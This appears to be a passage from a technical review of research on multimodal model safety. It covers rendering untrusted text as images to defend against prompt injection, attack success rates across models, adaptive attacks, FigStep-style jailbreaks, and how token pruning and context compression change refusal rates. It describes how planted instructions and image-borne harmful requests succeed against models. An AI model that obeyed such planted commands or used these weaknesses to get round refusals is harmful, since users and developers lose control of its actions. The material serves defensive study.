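*Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) reported a similar result in a small test of image editing. An instruction written on the worksheet was to mark the answers in red, but the typed instruction was to use blue. All 50 edited worksheets had blue marks and no red ones.

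The preference for text seems to apply to commands but not to information in general. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) found that when an image and its caption disagree about a fact, some models report what is in the image and others report what is in the caption.

### Moving untrusted text into images

Zhang and colleagues used this preference to build Pictionary, a defence against prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize an email that contains a planted instruction to transfer $500 to a stranger. Normally, the model receives both the email and the user's request as text. With Pictionary, a small program converts the email into an image of black type on a white page, while the system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions stay as text. The model can still read the email,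 but the planted instruction is now in the form that models are less likely to obey.

The program renders every tool output as an image, so it doesn't have to guess which web page or email contains an attack, and it doesn't filter or rewrite anything. Some older defences instead put markers around untrusted text, but an attacker can type a fake closing marker to make the planted instruction look trusted. An attacker who controls only the words of an email has no similar way to turn the image back into text.

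The defence does nothing when the untrusted material is already an image, such as a scanned letter or a screenshot. It therefore doesn't protect agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen.

### Results on ten models

The researchers tested ten models on two sets of tasks. In DirectInject, which they built, the user asks for a summary of a document and answers to three questions about it. The document also contains an instruction to use an unrelated tool, for example to delete a file or look up a password. Four documents and 14 planted goals give 56 combinations, and an attack succeeds if the model calls the tool. AgentDojo, an existing benchmark, simulates an agent that works in several steps with a bank account, office software, travel bookings or Slack. An attack in AgentDojo succeeds only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal, such as sending money to the right account.

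The researchers phrased each planted instruction in seven fixed ways. In AgentDojo, they counted a combination as compromised if any of the seven phrasings worked, and the DirectInject figures are consistent with the same rule. The table gives the attack success rate for seven of the models.

| Model | DirectInject, text | DirectInject, image | AgentDojo, text | AgentDojo, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
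| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 22.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 46.4% | 90.0% | 49.2% |

Rendering never raised the attack success rate. The rate with images was below 1% on both benchmarks for the three models not in the table (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano). Rendering also weakened the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-plus and Grok 4.3, but with images they still obeyed the planted instruction in more than half of the DirectInject combinations.

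Some attacks delivered as images could fail because the model misreads the attacker's account number, not because it ignores the command. Zhang and colleagues checked this by also counting attempts with wrong or incomplete details as successes. On AgentDojo, this raised the success rate for images by at most 6.2 points, and images remained safer than text for every model that text attacks had compromised. Misreading therefore explains only a small part of the difference.

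Converting the documents to speech also lowered the attack success rate on DirectInject, from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio-Mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. With images, drawing the text inside a mock page of search results lowered the rate by a further 6 to 8 points for three of the models that had stayed vulnerable. Perhaps the familiar frame makes models more likely to treat the words as content to read than as instructions to follow, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

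### Attackers who adapt

Testing only a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is, since a real attacker can try others. The researchers therefore used two automated methods to search for attacks that worked against images, and seven experts spent 144 hours looking for more. They pooled the successful attacks and tried them on six models in AgentDojo's banking tasks, counting a task as compromised if any attack succeeded.

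Rendering still helped some models a lot. The attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed vulnerable to almost every attack, at 97.8%. The most capable models gained little because they already resisted most typed attacks. In the experts' part of the test, which covered 42 combinations, GPT-5.5 went from 19.0% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 14.3% to 11.9%, a difference of one combination for each model.

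### What the planted command asks for

Another paper, *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, tested six models on documents with planted commands to change the answer to a question. It separates three kinds of command: adding a line to the answer, putting it in a different format, and replacing it with a fixed phrase.

| Model | Add a line, text → image | Change the format, text → image | Replace the answer, text → image |
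|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0.0% | 72.1% → 0.0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0.0% | 5.1% → 0.0% | 0.9% → 0.0% |

When the document was an image, Qwen almost stopped obeying planted commands to add lines, but it still obeyed commands to replace its whole answer 78% of the time. Gemini showed the reverse pattern. Testing only one kind of command could therefore have made either model look safe. Haiku 5.5 rarely obeyed planted commands even when they were text, so rendering them as an image could not lower the rate much.

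The protection also depends on how the attacker presents the command. When the command was on its own page and referred to the user's question, Qwen added the requested phrase correctly in 51% of image trials. With eight different attempts per document, attackers who asked Qwen or Gemini to add a line or change the format succeeded almost as often with images as with text, but GPT-5-nano was much more resistant.

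Sharper or larger type weakened the protection too. For Qwen, enlarging the font from 20 to 32 raised the success rate of answer replacement by more than 25 points. At the coarsest setting, Qwen also answered ordinary questions less accurately, so part of the apparent safety of tiny or blurry type comes from the model being unable to read the page well.

### Reading a command without following it

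When models don't follow a command in an image, they can often still transcribe it, so poor reading can't be the whole explanation. In one test, Gemini correctly transcribed 91% of the commands to add a line but carried out only 38% of them.

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* also compared each page image with a transcript made by text-recognition software. The model received the transcript, including its recognition errors, as text. Qwen obeyed commands to add a line or change the format 71.0% of the time with the original text, 41.8% with the flawed transcript and 1.1% with the image. The recognition errors reduced obedience, but changing from text to image reduced it more.

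A user's typed permission can make a model more likely to obey commands in an image, though the effect varies by model. Another experiment kept the page the same and changed only the user's typed message, which either forbade or permitted the model to carry out operations requested in the document. With permission, Gemini obeyed every command in the image, and Qwen obeyed many more than it did without it. GPT-5-nano obeyed nearly all the commands when they were typed but far fewer when they were in an image.

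To locate the command inside Qwen, the researchers then stopped the rest of the model from attending to the tokens at the command's position. For typed commands, this cut the success rate from 91% to zero for adding a line and from 83% to zero for changing the format. For commands in images, the rates fell only from 53% to 47% and from 79% to 76%. Only blocking the entire page stopped these commands. The vision encoder relates all parts of a page to one another, so it had already spread the command into vision tokens elsewhere on the page. Removing the tokens that cover a suspicious sentence may therefore leave the instruction in place.

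### What the defence costs

Rendering tool outputs as images to defend an agent can also make it worse at its job. On τ²-Bench, where agents handle multi-step customer-service requests, rendering every tool output lowered task success by only 0.9 to 2.1 points across three models. The drop was larger for two of the three models tested on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software problems. Success fell from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%.

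Chance could account for part of a 10-point drop on 100 tasks, but a loss is also clearly to be expected, because the agent has to quote existing code exactly to edit a file, and one wrong character makes the edit fail. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of edits that failed because the quoted code didn't match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Agents can retry failed edits, which explains why they still finished most of the tasks they had finished before.

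Layout can also affect how many tasks a model completes. When Zhang and colleagues drew long tool outputs as single tall images, Anthropic's service rejected many of the images, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed only 14% of the tasks in a small test. It completed 99% when they split the same outputs into pages, and 90% when they used text.

Used this way, rendering lengthens the input instead of compressing it. A typical tool output in the customer-service test took about 60 tokens as text and roughly 700 to 1,350 as a page image. Total costs rose by 26% to 55%. Tools that render text to save money pack far more characters into each image, so the Pictionary results aren't a direct measure of how much protection their denser pages would give.

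*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* tested six models on question answering. Most answered the original questions about as well from images as from text, but on questions that required combining two passages, Qwen's score dropped from 59.2 to 36.7. The scores of Haiku 5.5 and Gemini did not drop.

### Does training on text create the preference?

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Most of the training examples have typed instructions. Images usually appear as things to describe or answer questions about, so this training does less to make the model treat words in an image as instructions.

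They tested this by comparing four open models before and after instruction tuning.

| Model | Typed attacks, before → after tuning | Pictured attacks, before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% → 26.2% | 0.0% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% → 69.0% | 0.0% → 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% → 90.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% → 57.1% | 2.4% → 4.8% |

In every case, instruction tuning increased obedience to typed attacks more than to pictured ones. Three of the four untuned models had only a small gap between the two, but they rarely obeyed planted instructions in any form, so the gap could not have been large. The fourth, InternVL3.5-38B, already had a gap of almost 48 points. Instruction tuning seems to widen the gap, although the tuned versions also went through other training at the same time. The comparison doesn't show that tuning is necessary for a gap.

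In a second experiment, the researchers trained three open models to carry out 12,379 harmless instructions rendered as images. None of the examples contained an attack. On DirectInject, the success rate of attacks presented as images rose by 13 to 19 points in all three models after this training. The vision encoders stayed frozen during training, so the increase came from changes in how the language models used their output.

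This is good evidence that ordinary training can weaken the protection, but weaker evidence about where the preference came from, because the researchers did not train a comparison group on the same instructions as text. That training might also have made the models more obedient to all instructions, including attacks shown as images.

### Could training for efficiency remove the protection?

Developers who want to save tokens have a reason to train models to work as well from images as from text. Cheng and colleagues trained Glyph on documents rendered as images. *AgentOCR* (2026) describes an agent that stores its history as images and uses reinforcement learning to learn how strongly to compress them. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that models reason step by step far less often when a problem is given as an image, and that a simple training method substantially narrows the resulting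 performance gap.

Training of this kind could plausibly remove some of the protection Pictionary relies on, though this is an inference. If a model learns to treat rendered text like typed text, it may also learn to obey commands in that text. The risk is greatest when the training examples include instructions to carry out, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Training a model only to answer questions about rendered documents might have a smaller effect. Training agents to operate computers from screenshots could also weaken the protection.

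But training can also teach a model which instructions in images to ignore. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, gave two Qwen models typed system instructions paired with user requests, half of which conflicted with the system instruction. The conflicts were over mundane matters, such as the required number of paragraphs. The models earned a reward for following the system instruction when the two conflicted and the user's request when they didn't.

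The researchers then tested the models on FigStep, a jailbreak that puts a harmful request in an image. A typed safety prompt alone lowered the smaller model's attack success rate from 28.0% to 13.8%. With the same prompt, training on typed requests lowered it to 9.8%, training on requests in images to 8.5%, and training on a mixture to zero. On another jailbreak, which splits the harmful request between text and image, the rate was 27.0% with the prompt alone and 5.4% after training on the mixture. The improvement depended on training examples with conflicting instructions, and adding images to the training data did not explain it.

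These jailbreaks came from the user rather than from instructions planted by a third party, so the results don't directly contradict the increase that Zhang and colleagues measured. They do suggest that models could be trained to read images without obeying everything in them, by including training examples where the model should not follow the instruction in the image.

### When the developer's own rules become an image

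Pictionary keeps trusted instructions as text and turns untrusted material into images. A tool that renders the system prompt as an image to save tokens, such as pxpipe, can do the opposite. It leaves short tool outputs as text, so if one contains a planted command, the model receives the attacker's words as text and some of the developer's rules as an image.

The rules probably lose authority, but this too is an inference. No published test seems to render a real system prompt as an image and measure whether the model still obeys it over a conflicting request. The closest evidence is the test with 21 pairs of instructions, where typed text won in every model. But that test gave neither instruction a special role, and a model might still recognize a rendered system prompt as coming from the developer.

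Models nearly always follow an instruction that arrives as an image when nothing contradicts it. So an assistant that receives its rules as an image could behave perfectly until a user or a planted command asks for something the rules forbid.

The experiment with typed permission suggests that a short typed sentence telling the model to treat the image as binding rules might help. But GPT-5-nano responded only weakly to the permission, so this may not be reliable. Keeping the prohibitions themselves as text is safer, and it uses few tokens if most of the prompt is tool documentation.

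Training a model to treat instructions in images as user input might fix the problem for developers whose images come from users, but worsen it for developers who render their own rules as images. Sansoterra and colleagues gave their models this instruction in a system prompt. A model that learned it thoroughly would give a developer's rendered rules no more weight than a user's message.

### Why weaker refusal and weaker obedience can coexist

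A model refuses some harmful requests less often when they arrive as images, yet it also obeys commands shown in images less. This may seem contradictory, because if the model treats instructions in images as less authoritative, harmful requests in images should fail more often.

The difference depends on whether the model has another task. In a jailbreak, the image usually contains the user's request, or the typed text asks the model to respond to the image. Models readily follow a pictured instruction when they have no competing task, so the outcome depends mainly on whether they recognize the request as one to refuse. Refusal can be weaker for images, especially degraded ones.

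In a prompt injection, the user has typed a request, such as summarizing an email, that differs from the planted command. The model can ignore the command and still do everything the user asked. Refusal often isn't involved, because the model doesn't treat the command as its task. Zhang and colleagues also describe refusal and instruction-following as separate behaviours that are both weaker for images.

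Rendering text as an image can therefore make one application safer and another more dangerous. Suppose a page contains a request for instructions to break into a computer network. If the page is an attachment that the user wants summarized, rendering it as an image makes the model less likely to act on the request. If the user types "do what this page asks", the request becomes the user's own, and the main concern is that the model is less likely to refuse a harmful request when it arrives as an image.

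## What happens to safety when image tokens are pruned or merged?

Pruning image tokens can make a model comply with harmful requests more often, depending on which tokens are removed and where in the model. In the most detailed study so far, six common pruning methods raised the attack success rate against an older open model by 6 to 9 points, while removing the same number of tokens at random left the rate almost unchanged. On two newer models, pruning made refusals more frequent on some tests and eliminated them on others.

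In pruning, the vision encoder converts the whole image, at full resolution, into vision tokens, and software then discards some of them. Lowering an image's resolution is different because it removes detail before the encoder receives the image. LLaVA-1.5, the open model in the main study, represents each image with 576 vision tokens, so pruning 75% of them leaves 144.

### How the software chooses tokens

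A pruning method scores every vision token and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Some methods, such as HiPrune and FasterVLM, base the score on attention within the image. They tend to keep prominent objects and drop plain background, whatever the user has asked. Others, such as TRIM and SparseVLM, score each token by its relevance to the user's text. If the question is about a street sign, they are meant to keep the tokens that cover the sign.

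*When Text Matters* (Kang, Park et al., 2026) found that selecting tokens based on the image alone can miss details the question depends on. Selection based on the text can also miss them if it happens early in the language model, because attention from the text to the image becomes a better guide in the middle layers. According to *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025), attention scores are also biased, largely regardless of content, toward tokens late in the sequence and a few uninformative "sink" tokens. A pruning method that relies on these scores can therefore keep useless tokens.

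Query-based compression combines image tokens instead of selecting among them. Developers train a small set of vectors, called queries, to gather information from the entire image, and the language model receives only the resulting tokens. MQT-LLaVA reduces an image to a few tokens this way, and LLaVA-Mini reduces it to one. Query-based compression requires training, whereas developers can add most pruning methods to a model that is already trained.

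### Merging similar tokens

Merging aims to lose less information by averaging tokens that resemble each other. The best-known method is ToMe, which *Token Merging* (2022) introduced for vision encoders. In each layer, it reduces the number of tokens by a fixed number r:

1. It deals the tokens alternately into two groups, A and B.
2. For each token in A, it finds the most similar token in B by comparing their keys, the vectors that attention already uses to match tokens.
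3. It keeps the r most similar pairs and ignores the rest.
4. It averages the tokens in each remaining pair.
5. It puts the two groups back together.

A merged token may represent many patches, so ToMe records its size, s, and gives larger tokens more weight in later averages. It also corrects the attention calculation:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + log s).

Here QKᵀ/√d is the usual attention score. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides by their sum, so adding log s to a token's score multiplies its exponential by s. A token merged from four identical patches therefore receives as much attention as the four would separately. Without the correction, it would count as only one patch.

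When Token Merging (ToMe) removed 98% of an image classifier's tokens over 24 layers, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.3%. Pruning the same number of tokens based on attention lowered accuracy to 79.5%.

No one seems to have tested ToMe's effect on safety directly. In the closest test, *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (Gu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used average pooling, which averages groups of tokens whether or not they are similar. Across three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from 15.5% to 21.3% for LLaVA-OneVision and barely changed for Qwen2.5-VL, from 20.4% to 19.8%. These results give no sign that averaging weakens refusal, but ToMe merges tokens by similarity and could have a different effect.

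### Eight methods on one model

*Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight compression methods with the uncompressed LLaVA-1.5-7B on three sets of attacks. MM-SafetyBench pairs questions with generated pictures and images of words that supply the harmful content, FigStep puts harmful instructions into an image as text, and JailBreakV combines text jailbreaks with images. Language models judged most of the answers. The usefulness score in the table averages four tests of general ability.

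| Method | What determines the remaining tokens | Tokens removed | ASR | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | – | 0% | 54.0% | 64.5 |
| Random pruning | Chance | 75% | 52.7% | 63.0 |
| HiPrune | Attention within the image | 75% | 59.8% | 63.3 |
| PruMerge | Attention within the image | 75% | 61.9% | 61.1 |
| FasterVLM | Attention within the image | 75% | 63.2% | 64.3 |
| TRIM | Relevance to the text | 75% | 62.3% | 63.8 |
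| SparseVLM | Relevance to the text | 75% | 62.7% | 61.8 |
| FitPrune | Relevance to the text | 75% | 63.1% | 64.3 |
| MQT-LLaVA | Trained queries | 99.3% | 46.8% | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini | Trained queries | 99.8% | 32.0% | 64.6 |

All six methods that choose tokens by importance made the model comply with harmful requests more often. The text-guided methods did about one point worse on average than the image-based ones, a difference too small to mean much. For the five methods with separate results, compliance rose least on JailBreakV, probably because much of that attack is in the typed text, which pruning doesn't change.

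Random pruning is the most informative comparison in the table. It removed as many tokens as the other pruning methods but didn't raise the ASR, so the increase must come from which tokens the other methods removed, not how many.

### How losing the background could strengthen a harmful request

Wang and colleagues think the choice matters because of how attention divides its weight. Suppose an image shows a weapon in front of a wall. Pruning by importance keeps the weapon and drops most of the wall. Attention weights always sum to one, so the weight that went to the wall now goes to the remaining tokens, many of which show the weapon.

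Let S be the total attention weight on harmful content before division by the total, and N the weight on harmless background. The harmful share of attention is then

ρ = S / (S + N).

With S = 2 and N = 8, the harmful content's share is 2/10 = 0.2. If pruning removes three quarters of the background and nothing else, N falls to 2 and the share rises to 2/4 = 0.5, even though the harmful content is no stronger than before. Random pruning removes three quarters of both on average, leaving S = 0.5 and N = 2, so the share stays at 0.5/2.5 = 0.2.

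This calculation leaves out the text the model also attends to, because Wang and colleagues say it doesn't change the conclusion. Including it does change the size of the effect. If the text has a weight of 10, the harmful share starts at 2/20 = 0.10 and rises to only 2/14 = 0.14 when pruning removes the background. With text included, random pruning lowers the share to 0.5/12.5 = 0.04, because the whole image has less influence relative to the text.

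The results for random pruning fit this version at least as well. On MM-SafetyBench, the attack success rate was 59.4% without pruning, 60.1% with half the tokens removed at random, 55.6% with 80% removed, 52.2% with 90% removed and 34.9% with 99% removed. But with 99% of the image tokens gone, the model may also be unable to identify the harmful request.

The same reasoning suggests that merging could be safer than pruning. If eight background tokens with a weight of 1 each merge into two, ToMe's size correction counts each merged token as four, so N stays at 8 and the harmful share stays at 0.2. Without the correction, N would fall to 2, as it does with pruning. The language model would have to apply the correction too, since ToMe was designed for the vision encoder. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

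### Evidence for the explanation

To test their explanation, the researchers changed how evenly the model spread its attention over the tokens that TRIM had kept. They divided the attention scores for image tokens by a number called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the weights more even, and a temperature of 1 leaves them as they are. They measured evenness by entropy,

H = −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ,

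where αᵢ is token i's share of the attention on the image. Entropy is highest when every token has an equal share and zero when one token has it all.

As the temperature fell from 1.9 to 1.0, entropy dropped from 2.8 to 2.3 and the ASR on MM-SafetyBench rose from 58% to 65%. This is better evidence than a correlation between methods, because only the attention changed, not the tokens. However, accuracy on science questions varied between 60% and 69%. Unmodified TRIM scores 69.5%, so the lower scores must come from the higher temperatures. Evening out attention apparently lowered accuracy by up to nine points, more than it lowered the ASR, and some of the drop in compliance could have come from the model understanding the images less well.

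The other evidence is weaker. Entropy was 3.4 without pruning, 3.2 with random pruning and between 2.2 and 2.8 with the six selective methods, which matches the explanation. But among the six, FasterVLM had the highest ASR and the second-highest entropy. Removing the foreground of the images lowered the ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 59.4% to 50.0%, while removing the background raised it to 65.9%. The two results for background removal match TRIM's to two decimal places, so they are probably TRIM's results and not a separate experiment.

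LLaVA-Mini is hard to fit into this explanation. Wang and colleagues attribute its low ASR to balanced attention, since its query combines harmful and harmless content from the whole image. But LLaVA-Mini has a single vision token, so its entropy is zero by their measure, which means the most concentrated attention possible. The balance would have to arise earlier, when the query gathers information from the image, a step the entropy figures don't cover.

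The query-based systems differ from LLaVA-1.5 in their training as well as their number of tokens, and that training may have changed how readily they refuse. Extreme compression could also have removed details that the attacks need, as random pruning at 99% probably did. LLaVA-Mini scored well on usefulness, so it could still answer general questions about images, but it may not have been able to read the harmful instructions in FigStep. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train the same model on the same data with and without the queries, and check how well each version can read the attack images.

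### Did usefulness really stay the same?

As Wang and colleagues increased pruning from 0% to 80%, the attack success rate rose while usefulness stayed about level. Both collapsed only beyond 95%. This is what one would expect if pruning keeps the foreground. Most questions are about the main object in a picture, so the model can still answer them. The harmful content is usually in the foreground too, so it also survives. A developer who measured only usefulness would see no reason to prune less.

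But usefulness tests can miss a lot of the damage from pruning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, repeatedly pruned tokens at random and checked which questions models still got right. On several popular tests, including one of the four Wang and colleagues used, over 80% of the questions were each still answered correctly in at least eight of ten trials in most settings. Such questions are a poor test of whether a method keeps the right tokens.

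Redundancy explains part of this. If an image has M patches, any one of N patches is enough to answer the question, and pruning keeps B patches at random, the chance of keeping at least one useful patch is

p = 1 − C(M − N, B) / C(M, B),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 576 patches, 144 of them kept and ten that would each be enough, the chance is about 94%. A harmful picture can be redundant in the same way, which may be why random pruning did so little to protect the model until it became extreme.

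An average can also hide changes that cancel out. On Qwen3-VL-8B with 20% of the tokens left, right answers became wrong at a rate of 8.85%, while wrong answers became right at a rate of 7.76%. Many of the gains were probably unrelated to better use of the image. When LLaVA-1.5 had only 16 vision tokens, 76% of the questions that pruning reliably corrected were ones the model could answer from the text alone.

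*Does Acceleration Cause Hidden Instability in Vision Language Models?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found similar changes with ordinary questions and no attacker. HiRED, another token-reduction method, lowered LLaVA-1.5's average score over ten tests by only 0.6 points, but it changed 18% of the answers and turned 5.3% of them from right to wrong.

Some attacks work only when image tokens are compressed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Still There, No Longer Seen*, 2026) found adversarial images that models including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B handled correctly with all their image tokens but wrongly after compression. A safety test of the full model therefore doesn't cover the compressed one.

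### Putting some of the background back

Wang and colleagues also built a repair called Safety-Aware Pruning, which developers can add to an existing pruning method without training. It looks for tokens that receive a lot of attention from the text and whose vectors point away from a "safe" direction. The researchers obtain that direction by giving the model an instruction to answer safely and recording its activations. The score for a token v is

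(average attention from the text to v) × (1 − cosine similarity between v and the safe direction).

The method treats the ten highest-scoring tokens as suspicious. It then restores randomly chosen discarded tokens in place of the least important 10% of the kept ones, so the number of tokens stays the same. While the model writes its answer, the method moves 60% of the attention on the suspicious tokens to the restored ones. For example, if the suspicious tokens had 50% of the attention on the image, they would keep 20% and the restored tokens would gain 30 percentage points.

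Across five pruning methods, the repair lowered the average ASR from 60–63% to 45–50%, below the unpruned model's 54%. Usefulness changed by at most 1.4 points. The repair also kept nearly all the speed gain from pruning. TRIM took 55.9 milliseconds without the repair and 57.2 with it, compared with 94.3 for the unpruned model.

Most of the safety gain came from moving attention away from suspicious tokens. With TRIM on MM-SafetyBench, restoring tokens alone lowered the ASR from 65.9% to 63.9%, moving attention alone lowered it to 53.6%, and the two together lowered it to 52.8%. Restoring tokens mainly protected usefulness, so the repair's success is not strong evidence that missing background caused the problem. Moving attention might make an unpruned model safer too, but the published results cover only pruned models.

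The paper's headline reduction in ASR of "up to 62%" comes from a variant that also moves attention between text tokens. Combined with FasterVLM, this variant lowered the ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 72.0% to 10.3%, or by about 62 percentage points. The paper reports only attack results for this variant, so it might also refuse many harmless requests. The usefulness tests for the standard version use general questions and don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers also didn't test the repair against an attacker who knows how it works.

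### Pruning as a defence

Gu and colleagues use pruning to make models refuse more. They argue that some vision tokens fit poorly with the text the language model was trained on, and that these tokens disrupt the behavior it learned in safety training. Their method removes the vision tokens that receive the least attention from the later part of the user's text. The table compares refusal rates for Qwen2.5-VL on three sets of harmful requests. SafeBench uses FigStep images, and HADES combines images of words with harmful scenes.

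| Method | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 19.0% | 8.5% | 33.7% |
| FastV | 0.0% | 29.8% | 38.2% |
| PDrop | 4.5% | 20.2% | 38.6% |
| Average pooling | 16.3% | 8.1% | 34.9% |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 31.5% | 30.0% | 39.5% |

FastV and PDrop, two pruning methods designed only for speed, made the model refuse much less on SafeBench but more on the other two tests, including HADES. Whether pruning appears dangerous or protective therefore depends on which test is used.

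Gu and colleagues' method improved all three results, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that text-guided pruning made LLaVA-1.5 less safe. Their method is also text-guided, since it keeps the tokens that the text attends to most. The two studies used different models, but the layer where pruning happens may matter more. When Gu and colleagues moved FastV's pruning to layers 13 to 17 of Qwen's 28, Qwen's refusal rate on SafeBench rose from zero to 29.5%. They suggest that by the middle layers the text tokens have already absorbed the relevant information from the image. Pruning at that point could reduce the image's further influence after the model has had a chance to recognize what it shows.

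It also matters which tokens are pruned. Removing the tokens that fit the text best made the model refuse less, and random pruning fell between that and removing the worst-fitting tokens. This supports the idea that poorly fitting tokens can do harm, but they can also be useful. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* that keeping tokens with little direct connection to language sometimes improves a pruned model's performance.

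Gu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge the answers and score misunderstandings separately, so that misread requests would not count as refusals. By this stricter measure, Qwen's average refusal rate still rose from 40.0% to 50.1%. The gain therefore seems real, though its size depends on tuning. The researchers chose the best layer and pruning rate for each test, using a separate part of the same data. With one fixed layer for all tests, refusal on MM-SafetyBench rose by only about 2 points.

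As a defence, pruning is also fairly weak. Adding a protective prompt called AdaShield raised Qwen's refusal rate on SafeBench to 72.0%, and combining the prompt with pruning raised it to 93.8%. Pruning 75% of the tokens lowered the score on a text-reading test from 861 to 753 out of 1,000, a serious loss for anyone who renders documents as images. Pruning only 25% left the reading score at 855 and still raised refusal on SafeBench to 25.5%. The defence also helped against attackers who knew the pruning rule. They succeeded at most 32% of the time on a separate set of attacks, compared with up to 66% without it.

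*SafePTR* (2025) describes a more selective approach. In the early-middle layers, it compares both image and text tokens with a safety instruction and removes the ones that differ most. It then restores harmless features in later layers so the model can still do its task.

### Newer models and pages of text

All these safety results come from models that were already easy to attack. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and complied with more than half of the harmful requests before any pruning. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision are newer but refused only 15% to 20% of requests on average by the simpler measure. In a model with stronger safety training, a shift in attention might not be enough to turn a refusal into compliance. The shift could also do more damage, because such a model refuses more requests to begin with.

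No one seems to have published refusal rates with and without pruning for the leading open models of 2026 or for any commercial model. Comparisons with a "full" model are also becoming less clear, because some models already compress vision tokens by design. Sun and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their pruning tests for this reason.

The attacks in these studies use pictures of scenes and short phrases. A dense page of rendered text differs because it has little background apart from the margins, and almost every token covers words that could matter. Suppose a developer renders an assistant's rules as an image and a customer asks about a refund. Text-guided pruning would tend to keep the lines about refunds and might drop the line that forbids giving out other customers' addresses. The rule might survive in part, since the vision encoder can spread an instruction into tokens elsewhere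 on the page, as the experiments with planted commands showed. Nobody seems to have measured how often a model still follows a rule after pruning removes the tokens covering it.

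## Does refusal survive when a prompt is compressed into vectors or fewer words?

Developers can also compress text by training an encoder to turn it into a few vectors, or by using software that deletes words. In the one study that measured refusal with vectors, all four models refused harmful requests less often than with text, by 12 to 60 percentage points on the main test. Nobody seems to have published such a test for ordinary word deletion, although one team trained a word-deletion model to help other models recognize harmful requests.

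### How an encoder packs text into vectors

Learned-vector compression uses two models. The encoder turns the passage into vectors, and the decoder, the language model that writes the answer, receives these vectors instead of the passage's tokens.

*In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents a system of this kind, called ICAE. Its encoder is a copy of the open model Llama with extra trained weights equal to about 1% of the model's size. ICAE adds a fixed number of special tokens after the passage, 128 by default. As the encoder processes these tokens, they take in information from the passage. Their final vectors, called memory slots, then go to an unmodified Llama. With the default setting, ICAE compresses a 512-token passage by a factor of four.

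The first stage of training teaches the encoder to produce slots from which the decoder can reproduce the passage. It minimizes the loss

L = −log P(c | m₁, …, mₖ),

where c is the original text and m₁ to mₖ are the slots. The loss is low when the decoder gives the original text a high probability. Ge and colleagues also trained the encoder so that the decoder could continue the passage, and then on 240,000 examples that pair a compressed passage with a typed question or command and a good response.

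After the first two kinds of training, the decoder could reproduce passages of up to 300 tokens almost perfectly. It sometimes paraphrased longer ones, for example changing "The results prove" to "The experimental evidence proves". It could hardly reproduce random tokens.

ICAE uses the same number of slots for every passage. *ARC-Encoder* (Pilchen, Grave and Perez, 2025) instead makes the number of vectors proportional to the passage's length, typically one for every four or eight tokens. The encoder's last layer averages the queries (the vectors that attention uses to look up information elsewhere in the text) of neighbouring tokens. Training left the decoder unchanged and alternated between reconstructing the text and continuing it. After training on reconstruction alone, the decoder could reproduce short passages almost perfectly even at a compression ratio of 16, but it tended to repeat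 the whole passage when it should have picked out the relevant part.

In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained much larger systems, called Latent Context Language Models, on nearly 400 billion tokens each, training both the encoder and the decoder. The encoder has 0.6 billion parameters and the decoder has 4 billion. The encoder reads 1,024 tokens at a time and averages its vectors for each block of 4, 8 or 16 tokens into one. On the Ruler retrieval test with texts of about 4,000 tokens, the original decoder scored 94.5% with uncompressed text. The new systems scored 93.4% with 4-to-1 compression, 89.2% with 8-to-1 and 77.0% with 16-to-1.

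At the highest compression ratio, the model could also call a tool that returned the original text of any segment. This raised accuracy from 81% to 99% on a set of Ruler tasks in which facts are hidden in long texts.

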